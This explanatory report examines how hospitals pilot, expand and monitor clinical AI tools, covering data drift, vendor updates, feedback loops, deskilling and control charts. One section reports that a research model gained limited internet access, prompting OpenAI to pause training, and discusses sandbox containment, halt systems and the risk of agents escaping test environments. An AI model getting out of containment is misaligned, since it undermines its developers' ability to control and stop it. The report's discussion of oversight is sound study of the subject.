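The third scheme, published in September 2025, is voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health system group. It covers what a hospital's oversight of AI should include, such as a governance structure, checks for risk and bias, continuing quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. It is broader than the other two schemes but less specific about expansion, so a hospital that followed all of it would still have to decide whether three serious errors in 600 notes are too many.

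All three leave the thresholds to the deployer, which is partly unavoidable because the tolerable error rate depends on the tool. But *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that existing frameworks also leave a gap in the procedure, because they don't specify when a warning sign from monitoring should trigger a formal re-evaluation.

There seems to be no study showing that any of the three schemes improves patients' health or even reduces AI errors. Wells and colleagues report how many tools their screening rated low risk, which measures workload. In the wider literature, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI and found few validated tools. Most were meant for research, and only about 11% both called for tests on independent data and considered how those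 tests were designed. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* compares FAIR-AI with three other frameworks, and their developers relied on literature reviews, interviews, fieldwork or expert opinion.

It would be difficult to test fairly whether these schemes reduce AI failures. Hospitals that adopt one are likely to be richer and better staffed than those that don't, so they might have fewer failures anyway. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to a scheme, but serious failures are rare enough that the study would need many hospitals. For now, the case for these schemes depends on the reasoning behind them and on examples of problems that earlier checks would have caught.

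### Nebraska Medicine and Parkview Health

Two American health systems made very different decisions after their pilots. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after the tool's accuracy peaked near 80%. Hospitals compile these databases of diagnoses, stages and treatments from patient records, and public health agencies and researchers use them to track cancer trends.

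Whether 80% is bad depends on what it measures. If 80% of individual entries are correct, and a case has 20 entries with independent errors, only about 1% of cases would be entirely right. Staff would then have to check nearly everything against the record, which could take almost as long as doing the work themselves. If 80% of whole cases are correct, the tool might be useful, but only if staff could tell which cases to check.

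The plateau is a better reason to stop than the number itself. A tool that has gone from 60% to 80% in two months may deserve a pause, while one that has stayed at 80% through several rounds of changes probably needs a different approach. Nebraska Medicine's other projects may also have made stopping easier. Gamble's *Inside Job* reports that the organization has deployed more than 25 AI tools built in-house, so ending one pilot didn't mean giving up on AI.

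Parkview Health in Fort Wayne, Indiana, expanded quickly. According to *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review, Parkview introduced note-writing software systemwide in early 2025. That October, it released 18 generative features in its Epic records software to all providers at once, in clinics, emergency departments and hospital wards.

Parkview had run limited pilots first, so this was less reckless than it may sound. Mark Mabus, its chief medical informatics officer, treated the launch like the introduction of a new records system, with training for each department and support staff on site. A steering committee handles problems as they come up.

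The published results, though, mostly measure use. Parkview's systems went from processing about 60,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a month to 2 million by the end of October and 3 million by January 2026. This growth indicates that people tried the features, but it would be just as fast if the output were wrong. About a third of providers use the tools heavily, a third occasionally and a third hardly at all, so the heavy users' experience may not predict how the others will do.

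Releasing 18 features together also makes failures harder to trace. If errors in discharge summaries rise in November, the cause could be any of several features, or one feature summarizing another's mistake, and 18 features form 153 possible pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each feature had a 5% chance of a serious failure mode that the pilots missed. The chance that at least one feature had such a failure mode would then be about 60%. Parkview could have released the features in a different order in different departments, which would have made their effects easier to tell apart without slowing the rollout much.

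Nebraska may have given up a useful tool, and Parkview's features may work well. But Nebraska based its decision on how often the tool was right, and a deployer copying Parkview would want to add that measurement.

### The cost of waiting

Mabus argues that health systems should already be using generative AI: "It's here. Use it." The argument for speed is serious, because delay can also harm patients and staff. In the Thai clinics, for example, the eye-screening system would find about 66 more cases than specialists for every 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease. Once a clinic has results like these, some patients could lose their sight if it spends another year testing.

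Pilots can also drag on without leading to regular use. Alami and colleagues found that few of the AI projects at the Canadian hospital they studied had become part of regular services. Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos (2025) observe in *Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation* that examples of clinical AI adopted at scale are still scarce, as is the evidence that would normally guide decisions about adoption. Several people interviewed by Wells and colleagues worried that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave their health system behind.

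The note-writing example shows how the costs can be compared. Holding for ten weeks denies 400 clinicians about 20 minutes a day each, or roughly 6,700 hours in total. They would write about 200,000 notes in that time. With the tool, at the measured rate of 0.5%, about 1,000 would contain a serious error. The number without it depends on how often clinicians make such errors on their own:

| Serious error rate without the tool | Errors in 200,000 notes without the tool | Effect of a ten-week hold |
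|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 | Prevents about 600 errors |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | No difference in errors |
| 0.8% | 1,600 | Allows about 600 more errors |

In the last row, the cautious decision harms patients. The health system in the example never measured the rate without the tool, so its committee can't tell which row applies. Its criteria should have required that measurement, and it should use the ten weeks to check a sample of notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

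The argument for expanding quickly is weaker when the benefit is uncertain. The Thai clinics had a direct comparison with specialists, but many organizations know only that their staff like the tool. Even if the tool saves time, patients may not benefit if managers fill that time with more appointments.

Rapid expansion also helps find rare failures sooner because more people are using the tool, but a larger rollout does more damage while the deployer recognizes a failure and responds. Suppose a serious error happens once in 10,000 notes, and the deployer takes four weeks after the first case to switch the tool off. The pilot clinic writes 8,000 notes in those weeks, so it can expect about one more error. With all 440 clinicians using the tool, there would be 88,000 notes and about nine more errors. A deployer that wants to expand quickly should therefore work on its response time as well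 as its error rate.

The deployer can also avoid treating every tool alike. For example, FAIR-AI's quick screening leaves more time for reviewing tools that could hurt someone. Fixed decision dates help with stalled pilots. If one group of sites closely resembles the original sites, the deployer can expand there while it collects evidence about the rest.

### OpenAI's reviews before wider use

AI developers face a similar decision when they start using a new model themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, requires a review before staff start using a research model and another before the model is released to the public.

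The main precautions change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After public release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by outsiders and against misbehavior on a much larger scale.

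A hospital's silent trial is fairly safe because nobody sees the output. But a capable AI agent can cause trouble before it has any users, for instance by getting out of its test environment, so OpenAI needs controls from the start. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. These tests are like a hospital switching off its note-writing tool to see whether staff can cope, except that they check whether OpenAI can stop the system at all.

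OpenAI also wants evidence before a risky activity continues, even if nothing has gone wrong. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody anticipated.

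Staff use has the same weakness as a hospital pilot with keen volunteers. OpenAI's employees know far more about AI than most of its customers and probably ask for different things, so a model that works well for them may still fail in public use. OpenAI also both develops and deploys the model and has a commercial interest in releasing it, so it matters who conducts the reviews and whether they can refuse approval.

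## What changes after expansion

A decision to expand is based on results from particular patients, one software version and one group of users, all of which can change within months. The tool can also alter the outcomes that the deployer uses to judge it. Even a careful pilot's results therefore go out of date, and some common checks can lead a deployer to withdraw a useful tool or keep a harmful one.

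### Drift in the inputs

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, many hospitals were using version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case. They applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The totals for all 24 hospitals were:

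| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the three-week mark, patient numbers fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. The cancellations alone can't explain the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining patients would have produced only 953 a day, or about 14% of patients.

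Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that nurses at the University of Michigan found the number of sepsis alerts untenable. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

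*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, for example because a clinic starts seeing older patients.
- Label shift: the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.
- Concept drift: the same inputs come to mean something different, as a fever and fast breathing did once COVID-19 was spreading.

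A deployer can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Concept drift is harder to notice because the inputs may look the same as before. An overall accuracy figure can also miss drift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a study by Chi and colleagues in which a model's predicted risks became inaccurate, but its AUROC would have given little warning because the model still ranked patients about as well as before.

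### Updates from the vendor

After a hospital has tested a vendor's software, the vendor can replace it with a version that nobody there has tested. The old alert threshold may not suit the new version. At Michigan, the threshold for version 1 of the sepsis model was 6, but version 2 needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases.

The deployer can prepare for updates by keeping a set of reference cases with known answers, including every serious failure it has found so far, and running them on each new version. Suppose that the old and new versions of a tool each get 270 of 300 reference cases right:

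| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 258 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 18 |

Both versions are 90% accurate, but 12 of the new version's 30 errors are in cases the old version handled correctly. Staff who have learned where the tool usually fails would not expect these errors, so someone should read those 12 cases to see whether they have anything in common.

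A tool that drafts text may give different answers to the same case even without an update. If the old version gives different answers on 20 of 300 cases when run twice, 24 changed answers after an update are very little evidence that the update changed the tool's behavior. The deployer has to measure this variation before the update, because the vendor may retire the old version before anyone compares the two.

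*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that fixed cases can show that known failures have returned, but can't show that a checking method still works on current patients. It recommends that clinicians also review new cases. It also discusses systems in which a second AI model, the "judge," grades the first one's output. UW Health's use of a language model to select notes for its coders was a simple version of this. If the judge changes, the first model may appear to get better or worse when it has stayed the same. Running the judge again on cases clinicians have already graded can reveal this.

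Updates to other software can also affect an AI tool. According to *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024), two versions of a program that measures speech can produce different measurements from the same speech, which then affect the model that uses them. A hospital that tracks only the AI tool's version number would miss such a change. It can ask its vendors to announce updates in advance and, preferably, to let it delay them until it has run its checks.

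### How a useful tool can look inaccurate

Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 40 of the other 900. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
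| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60 of 100, or 60% | 30 of 70, or 43% |

The tool has spared 30 patients, but its measured accuracy is much worse than in the silent trial. When treatment prevents the outcome the tool predicted, the warning is counted as a false alarm, so more effective treatment lowers its measured accuracy.

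Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. In simplified form:

true positive predictive value = measured positive predictive value + (deteriorations prevented / patients flagged)

In the example, this is 30% + 30/100, or 60%. But the hospital doesn't know that doctors prevented 30 deteriorations. Seventy flagged patients stayed well, and their records don't show which 30 would have deteriorated without treatment and which 40 would have stayed well anyway. Ansari and colleagues estimate the number of prevented deteriorations from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors gave it after the tool arrived.

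The method recovered the true figures in simulations. In practice it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. It also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that keeps updating its scores.

#### Why retraining can do harm

A hospital that sees the measured deterioration rate for such patients fall to 30% may retrain the model on its latest records. The rate in those records is lower because the alerts led doctors to give the patients extra treatment, so the retrained model may estimate their risk at 30%. If the alert threshold is 40%, the alerts and the extra treatment stop, and the deterioration rate returns to 60%.

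*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on patients whose doctors did not use it. The hospital could get this data by withholding the output for a random group of patients, which raises the same ethical problem as a silent trial. If the tool in the example flags 1,000 patients a year and the hospital withholds 5% of the alerts, 30 of those 50 patients will deteriorate, 15 more than if their doctors had seen the alerts. With only 50 patients, the hospital's estimate of the tool's accuracy could still be off by about 14 percentage points either way.

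An easier check is to record how often clinicians act on the alerts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that if clinicians usually follow a model's recommendations, apparently poor accuracy could be a sign of success. If clinicians ignore the alerts, treatment prompted by them can't explain the drop in accuracy, and the model probably has a real problem.

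### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a prediction can also make a harmful tool look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

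With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumors: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A committee that looked only at accuracy would probably consider this an improvement.

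Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients above 10%. The transplant patients don't get it, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some patients like them.

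van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions. If acting on its predictions had changed anyone's outcome, the predictions would no longer match. The proof covers a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the new rule depends on a single yes-or-no feature. Real decisions are messier, so a deployer shouldn't treat good calibration as proof that a tool is useless. But neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy is enough to determine whether patients are better off.

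The deployer therefore also has to track who gets treated and what happens to them. A simple before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as McLeod's, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model.

### Changes in the users' skills

A pilot compares people who have a tool with people who don't, but using the tool may also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous.

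Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

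| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. If so, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. A trial run after doctors began using the software would have shown it raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the rate had been 28.4% before they began using it.

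Detection may have fallen for other reasons. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies of the kind studied. Busier doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. That would help explain why detection was below its earlier level even on days with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

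Later work has not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
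| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from those before AI. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and may have recovered from any loss of attention.

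The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single center, its team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years anyway.

The risk of losing skills is therefore plausible but uncertain, and a deployer can check for it fairly easily. If the tool is off on some days, as in Poland, the hospital can compare staff's unaided results with those from before the rollout. This only works if the hospital measured the earlier results, which is easy to forget while preparing for the new tool.

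### Control charts

Factories have long used *control charts* to notice when a process changes, and a deployer can use them for AI. Staff plot a measure, such as the daily share of patients with an alert, along with limits based on how much it normally varies. Someone should look for a cause when a point passes the warning limit, and if it passes the stop limit, they should also pause the tool, or at least its expansion, until they find one.

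For a share p of n patients, chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if a hospital has 400 patients and 9% of them normally set off an alert, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. Warning and stop limits are usually set two and three standard deviations from the average, so the upper warning limit is about 11.9% and the upper stop limit about 13.3%. A daily chart would cross a warning limit by chance roughly once every three weeks and a stop limit about once a year.

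In the spring of 2020, a hospital of this size that followed the average pattern of the 24 hospitals would have crossed its stop limit two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. It would have had only about 270 patients by then, which raises the limit to 14.2%, but 15% of them would have set off alerts. The total number of alerts had risen only 9%, which is within normal variation for one hospital. The chart would have given a warning about a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

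These limits are somewhat too narrow, because a patient who sets off an alert on Monday will often do so again on Tuesday. Limits calculated from several months of the hospital's own daily figures are safer. A hospital with 20 such charts could expect one to cross a stop limit by chance about every 18 days, so it should reserve stop limits for the measures that matter most.

An ordinary chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the share of patients with an alert rises from 9% to 10.4% and stays there, a chart with only stop limits takes about 44 days on average to signal. A *cumulative sum chart* adds up how far each day's figure exceeds the expected one, minus a small allowance, and signals when the total gets too large. With common settings, it would signal the same rise in about ten days.

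#### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Staff can update a chart of alerts every morning, but they can't measure accuracy until they know the outcomes. If a model that predicts death within six months starts to fail on March 1, the hospital won't have complete outcomes for that day's patients until September 1. At 50 patients a day, the model will have made about 9,200 more predictions by then. With some tools, such as the eye-screening system, staff may never learn the outcome of a wrong answer.

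*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the usual substitute, tracking the model's inputs and scores. These are available immediately, but tracking them can miss changes that matter to patients, such as concept drift. It can also raise false alarms, since a model may work just as well on a new mix of patients. For tools whose errors leave no trace, the deployer still needs experts to check a random sample of cases.

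Even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead if clinicians act on the predictions. In the earlier example, positive predictive value would fall from 60% to 30% and cross the chart's stop limit because the tool was helping. Ansari and colleagues note that one cumulative sum method designed for this problem became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

### What organizations do in practice

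There is little published evidence on how organizations monitor AI after expansion. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met its criteria. Only a few of those followed a tool in live use, and they came from wealthy countries and mostly concerned radiology. The review left out hospitals' internal reports, so there may be more monitoring than it could find. About half of American hospitals with predictive models report monitoring most of those models, but that figure doesn't show how they do it.

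Most of the published examples combine several kinds of information. Schinkel and colleagues tracked the accuracy of a model related to blood cultures, alongside hospital admissions and the share of cultures that were positive or contaminated. The model's performance stayed stable even as conditions changed. Thomas and colleagues had consultants read cases a second time, tracked patients who came back, and compared software versions. Cook and colleagues tracked technical failures, user feedback, and how often people used the tool. The responses they describe included changing which images went to the software and replacing a model.

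The review found almost no studies that compared monitoring methods, so nobody knows which of these measures prevents the most harm for the effort. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor routinely.

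## Why flawed tools stay in use

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results, and organizations often keep tools whose faults their own staff know. Sometimes keeping a flawed tool is a reasonable choice, but often nobody makes a decision because the people who could change the tool stop thinking about it soon after it arrives.

### The first few months

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organizations adapted to new technology. They found that people explored and modified the technology for a brief period after installation, then settled into a routine, often with problems still unresolved. Earlier research on innovation had mostly assumed that users improve a new tool gradually. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, their 1993 article for managers, says that effort dropped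 sharply after the first few months of use.

Later changes came in bursts, some after an event disrupted the routine and others when users discovered something new. *The episodic process of learning by using* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1996) describes the same alternation between short periods of change and longer periods of routine use.

Suppose a sepsis alert makes nurses choose a reason from a list whenever they dismiss it. In the first week, they discover that the top reason is the quickest to click. A year later, the hospital has thousands of dismissals with that same meaningless reason, new nurses learn to click it from their colleagues, and nobody thinks of this as a fault in the tool.

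Early changes are also the least informed, because users don't yet know what they will need. *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) studied 51 staff members of a computing project at MIT for four months. They could adjust almost everything about their software, from menus to keyboard commands, but were most likely to do so when they first learned a program. When asked what stopped them from changing more, 63% mentioned lack of time and 33% said the software was too hard to modify. Later changes usually followed an interruption, such as a new job or an office move. Software upgrades often prompted people to restore the old behavior, which 43% gave as a reason for customizing.

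This timing is awkward for AI tools because some failures have causes that don't exist in the first few months, such as the thinner plastic film that disrupted the solder paste profiler. If a failure first appears in the second year, there may be nobody assigned to fix it.

*Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments* (Orsoni, 1996), a thesis that Tyre supervised, discusses why the effort to fix a tool fades. Pressure to get ordinary work done grows, and members of the original team move to other projects. People also lower their expectations to match what the tool does. Since stopping work to fix something is expensive, they may save up problems and fix several at once.

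Orsoni interviewed managers and staff at seven service units at MIT, and six of them made changes in bursts. The dining services made theirs during the summer and winter breaks, because closing mid-semester would have annoyed customers. The exception was a computer service that split its staff in October 1995, so that one group handled daily support and the other worked only on new projects. After that, it made changes almost continuously. This one unit is weak evidence that the decline depends partly on whether anyone still has time to make changes.

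Orlikowski's later research complicates this account. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, people at the firm she studied kept adapting their work in ways nobody had anticipated. Orlikowski and Hofman argue in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management* that the changes around a new technology have no clear end, particularly when users can customize it. An earlier chapter, *Integrating New Tools into Information Work*, treats unchanging routines as more likely a sign of failure than of success.

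The two views are easier to reconcile if users' freedom to change the tool matters. Office staff can often rearrange their own software, while a nurse usually can't change an alert's threshold or wording. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* describes British hospitals where software can be installed or upgraded only after formal approval. When Skype upgraded itself automatically, it stopped working on clinic computers until an administrator authorized it again, and doctors had to hold some appointments by telephone. In a setting like this, users may not get another period of change after the early one.

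A deployer can plan a second period for adjusting a tool. *Adaptations and modifications to the 15-method in Danish general practice*, on a treatment method that Danish family doctors adopted, suggests reopening or extending the adjustment period if a practice is using the method poorly. Tyre and Orlikowski's article for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, reports that several leading Japanese firms had the same uneven pattern of adjustment as Western ones, but their managers deliberately made use of it. For an AI tool, this could mean bringing the pilot team back for a week after six months, when users know what bothers them.

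### Failures that leave no record

A hospital that follows up only the patients whom a tool flags can learn how many alerts were false, but not how many patients the tool missed. Suppose that two tools each flag 100 of 1,000 patients:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who have the condition | 10 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
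| Sensitivity | 75% | 33% |

If nobody checks the other 900 patients, the hospital's records look identical for both tools. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) made a similar argument in *Confidence in Judgment* about experts who choose among applicants. An interviewer sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have performed. If 80% of all applicants would have succeeded, about four in five of her hires would succeed even if she picked at random.

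Some missed cases come to light, but too slowly and in too many places for any one person to learn from them. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of 625,625 American screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. In this data, 136 of the radiologists read no mammograms from women who were diagnosed with cancer within the following year. The other 135 read 3,159 such mammograms and missed 456 of the cancers.

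That is about 23 cancers and three or four misses per radiologist, over as many as seven years. If software lowered detection by two percentage points, each radiologist would miss roughly half a cancer more over the whole period, which nobody could notice from experience. The researchers could count the misses only because they linked the mammograms to tumor registries.

Missing feedback hides some of a tool's benefits as well as its harms, so it doesn't by itself explain why people think well of the tool. But a radiologist may credit the software for a cancer she would have caught anyway, and she is likely to remember that case, while she may never hear about a cancer that both she and the software missed. Staff who do see a failure often work around it without telling anyone, as nurses did when supplies were missing.

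### Money already spent

People sometimes continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, a tendency that psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) made the idea well known with an experiment in which 240 business students played executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the division that was funded first about $8 million to $9.5 million.

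Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, separated the effect of past spending from that of responsibility. They asked people whether to spend $1 million developing an airplane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor had just begun selling a better one. 85% said yes when the project was already 90% complete, but only 17% did when it hadn't started. In a field experiment, they randomly gave discounts to some people buying season tickets at a theater. Those who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for those with discounts, but there was no clear difference in the second half.

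Replications have had mixed results:

- Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design.
- Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, had people play a computer game about digging for treasure and found only small, erratic effects.
- Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were somewhat more willing than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

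The effect therefore seems real but often small, and it depends on the situation. Evidence from organizations is more relevant to a hospital but harder to interpret. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may find it easier to admit their predecessors' mistakes. They may also want to record the losses early so that later results look better.

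Past spending can also be a legitimate reason to keep using a tool, as McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* A hospital that has trained 400 clinicians and connected a tool to its records needs less money to make it work than a hospital starting from nothing. The training is a reason to continue only because it lowers future costs. If a committee's main argument is that the hospital has already spent $2 million, someone should ask what the hospital can now do because of that spending.

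### Tools that come with something else

Nong and colleagues found in 2023 survey data that about four in five American hospitals with predictive models used ones from the company that supplied their electronic records. These models need no separate purchase and little integration work. But when a tool comes as part of a larger package, a hospital may never have to decide whether to expand its use, and dropping it may save no money.

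Suppose a sepsis alert comes free with the records system, while a better one costs $150,000 a year and needs its own security review. The hospital has to justify the better tool in a budget meeting but doesn't have to justify the one it already has. People then compare the prices first and the quality of the alerts second.

A long contract can also keep a flawed tool in use. If a hospital owes $200,000 a year for three more years whether or not it uses a tool, the fee shouldn't affect its decision to keep the tool. But dropping the tool can save staff time. An alert that goes off 30 times a day and takes five minutes to check uses about 900 hours a year. Because those hours don't appear on an invoice, a manager may conclude that keeping the tool costs nothing.

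How much this kind of lock-in matters for AI is unclear. Many organizations kept version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model for years after version 2 came out, but some may have been testing the new version or had other reasons to wait. There seems to be no study of how many hospitals keep an AI tool only because of a contract. A built-in alert can also be easy to turn off, as Michigan's pause during the pandemic showed. Bundling may do more to explain why hospitals don't examine a tool than why they can't get rid of it.

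### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The clearest historical case involves software for reading mammograms, and money played a large part in it. *Computer-aided detection*, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on an image, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs a closer look. In the United States, it spread long before anyone knew whether it helped:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The FDA approves CAD for mammography |
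| 2001 | Radiologists use it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms |
| 2002 | Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, increases its payment for CAD |
| 2007 | The first large study of everyday use finds lower accuracy with CAD |
| 2008 | Radiologists use it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms |
| 2012 | It reaches 83% of screening mammograms in a national research consortium |
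| 2015 | A larger study finds no benefit |
| 2017 | Medicare stops paying for CAD separately |

The early evidence was promising but came from collections of test images. *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000) examined older mammograms of women who later received a cancer diagnosis. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms had shown something worth investigating, and the software marked the right spot on 89 of them, or 77%. CAD could therefore point to cancers people had missed, but this result doesn't show that a radiologist would have acted on the mark, especially with many false marks on other images.

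The false marks were a serious problem. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each woman's mammogram and 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for every five cancers, most of which she will have seen without the software's help. She could easily become less attentive to the marks, or call back more women to be safe.

#### What the large studies found

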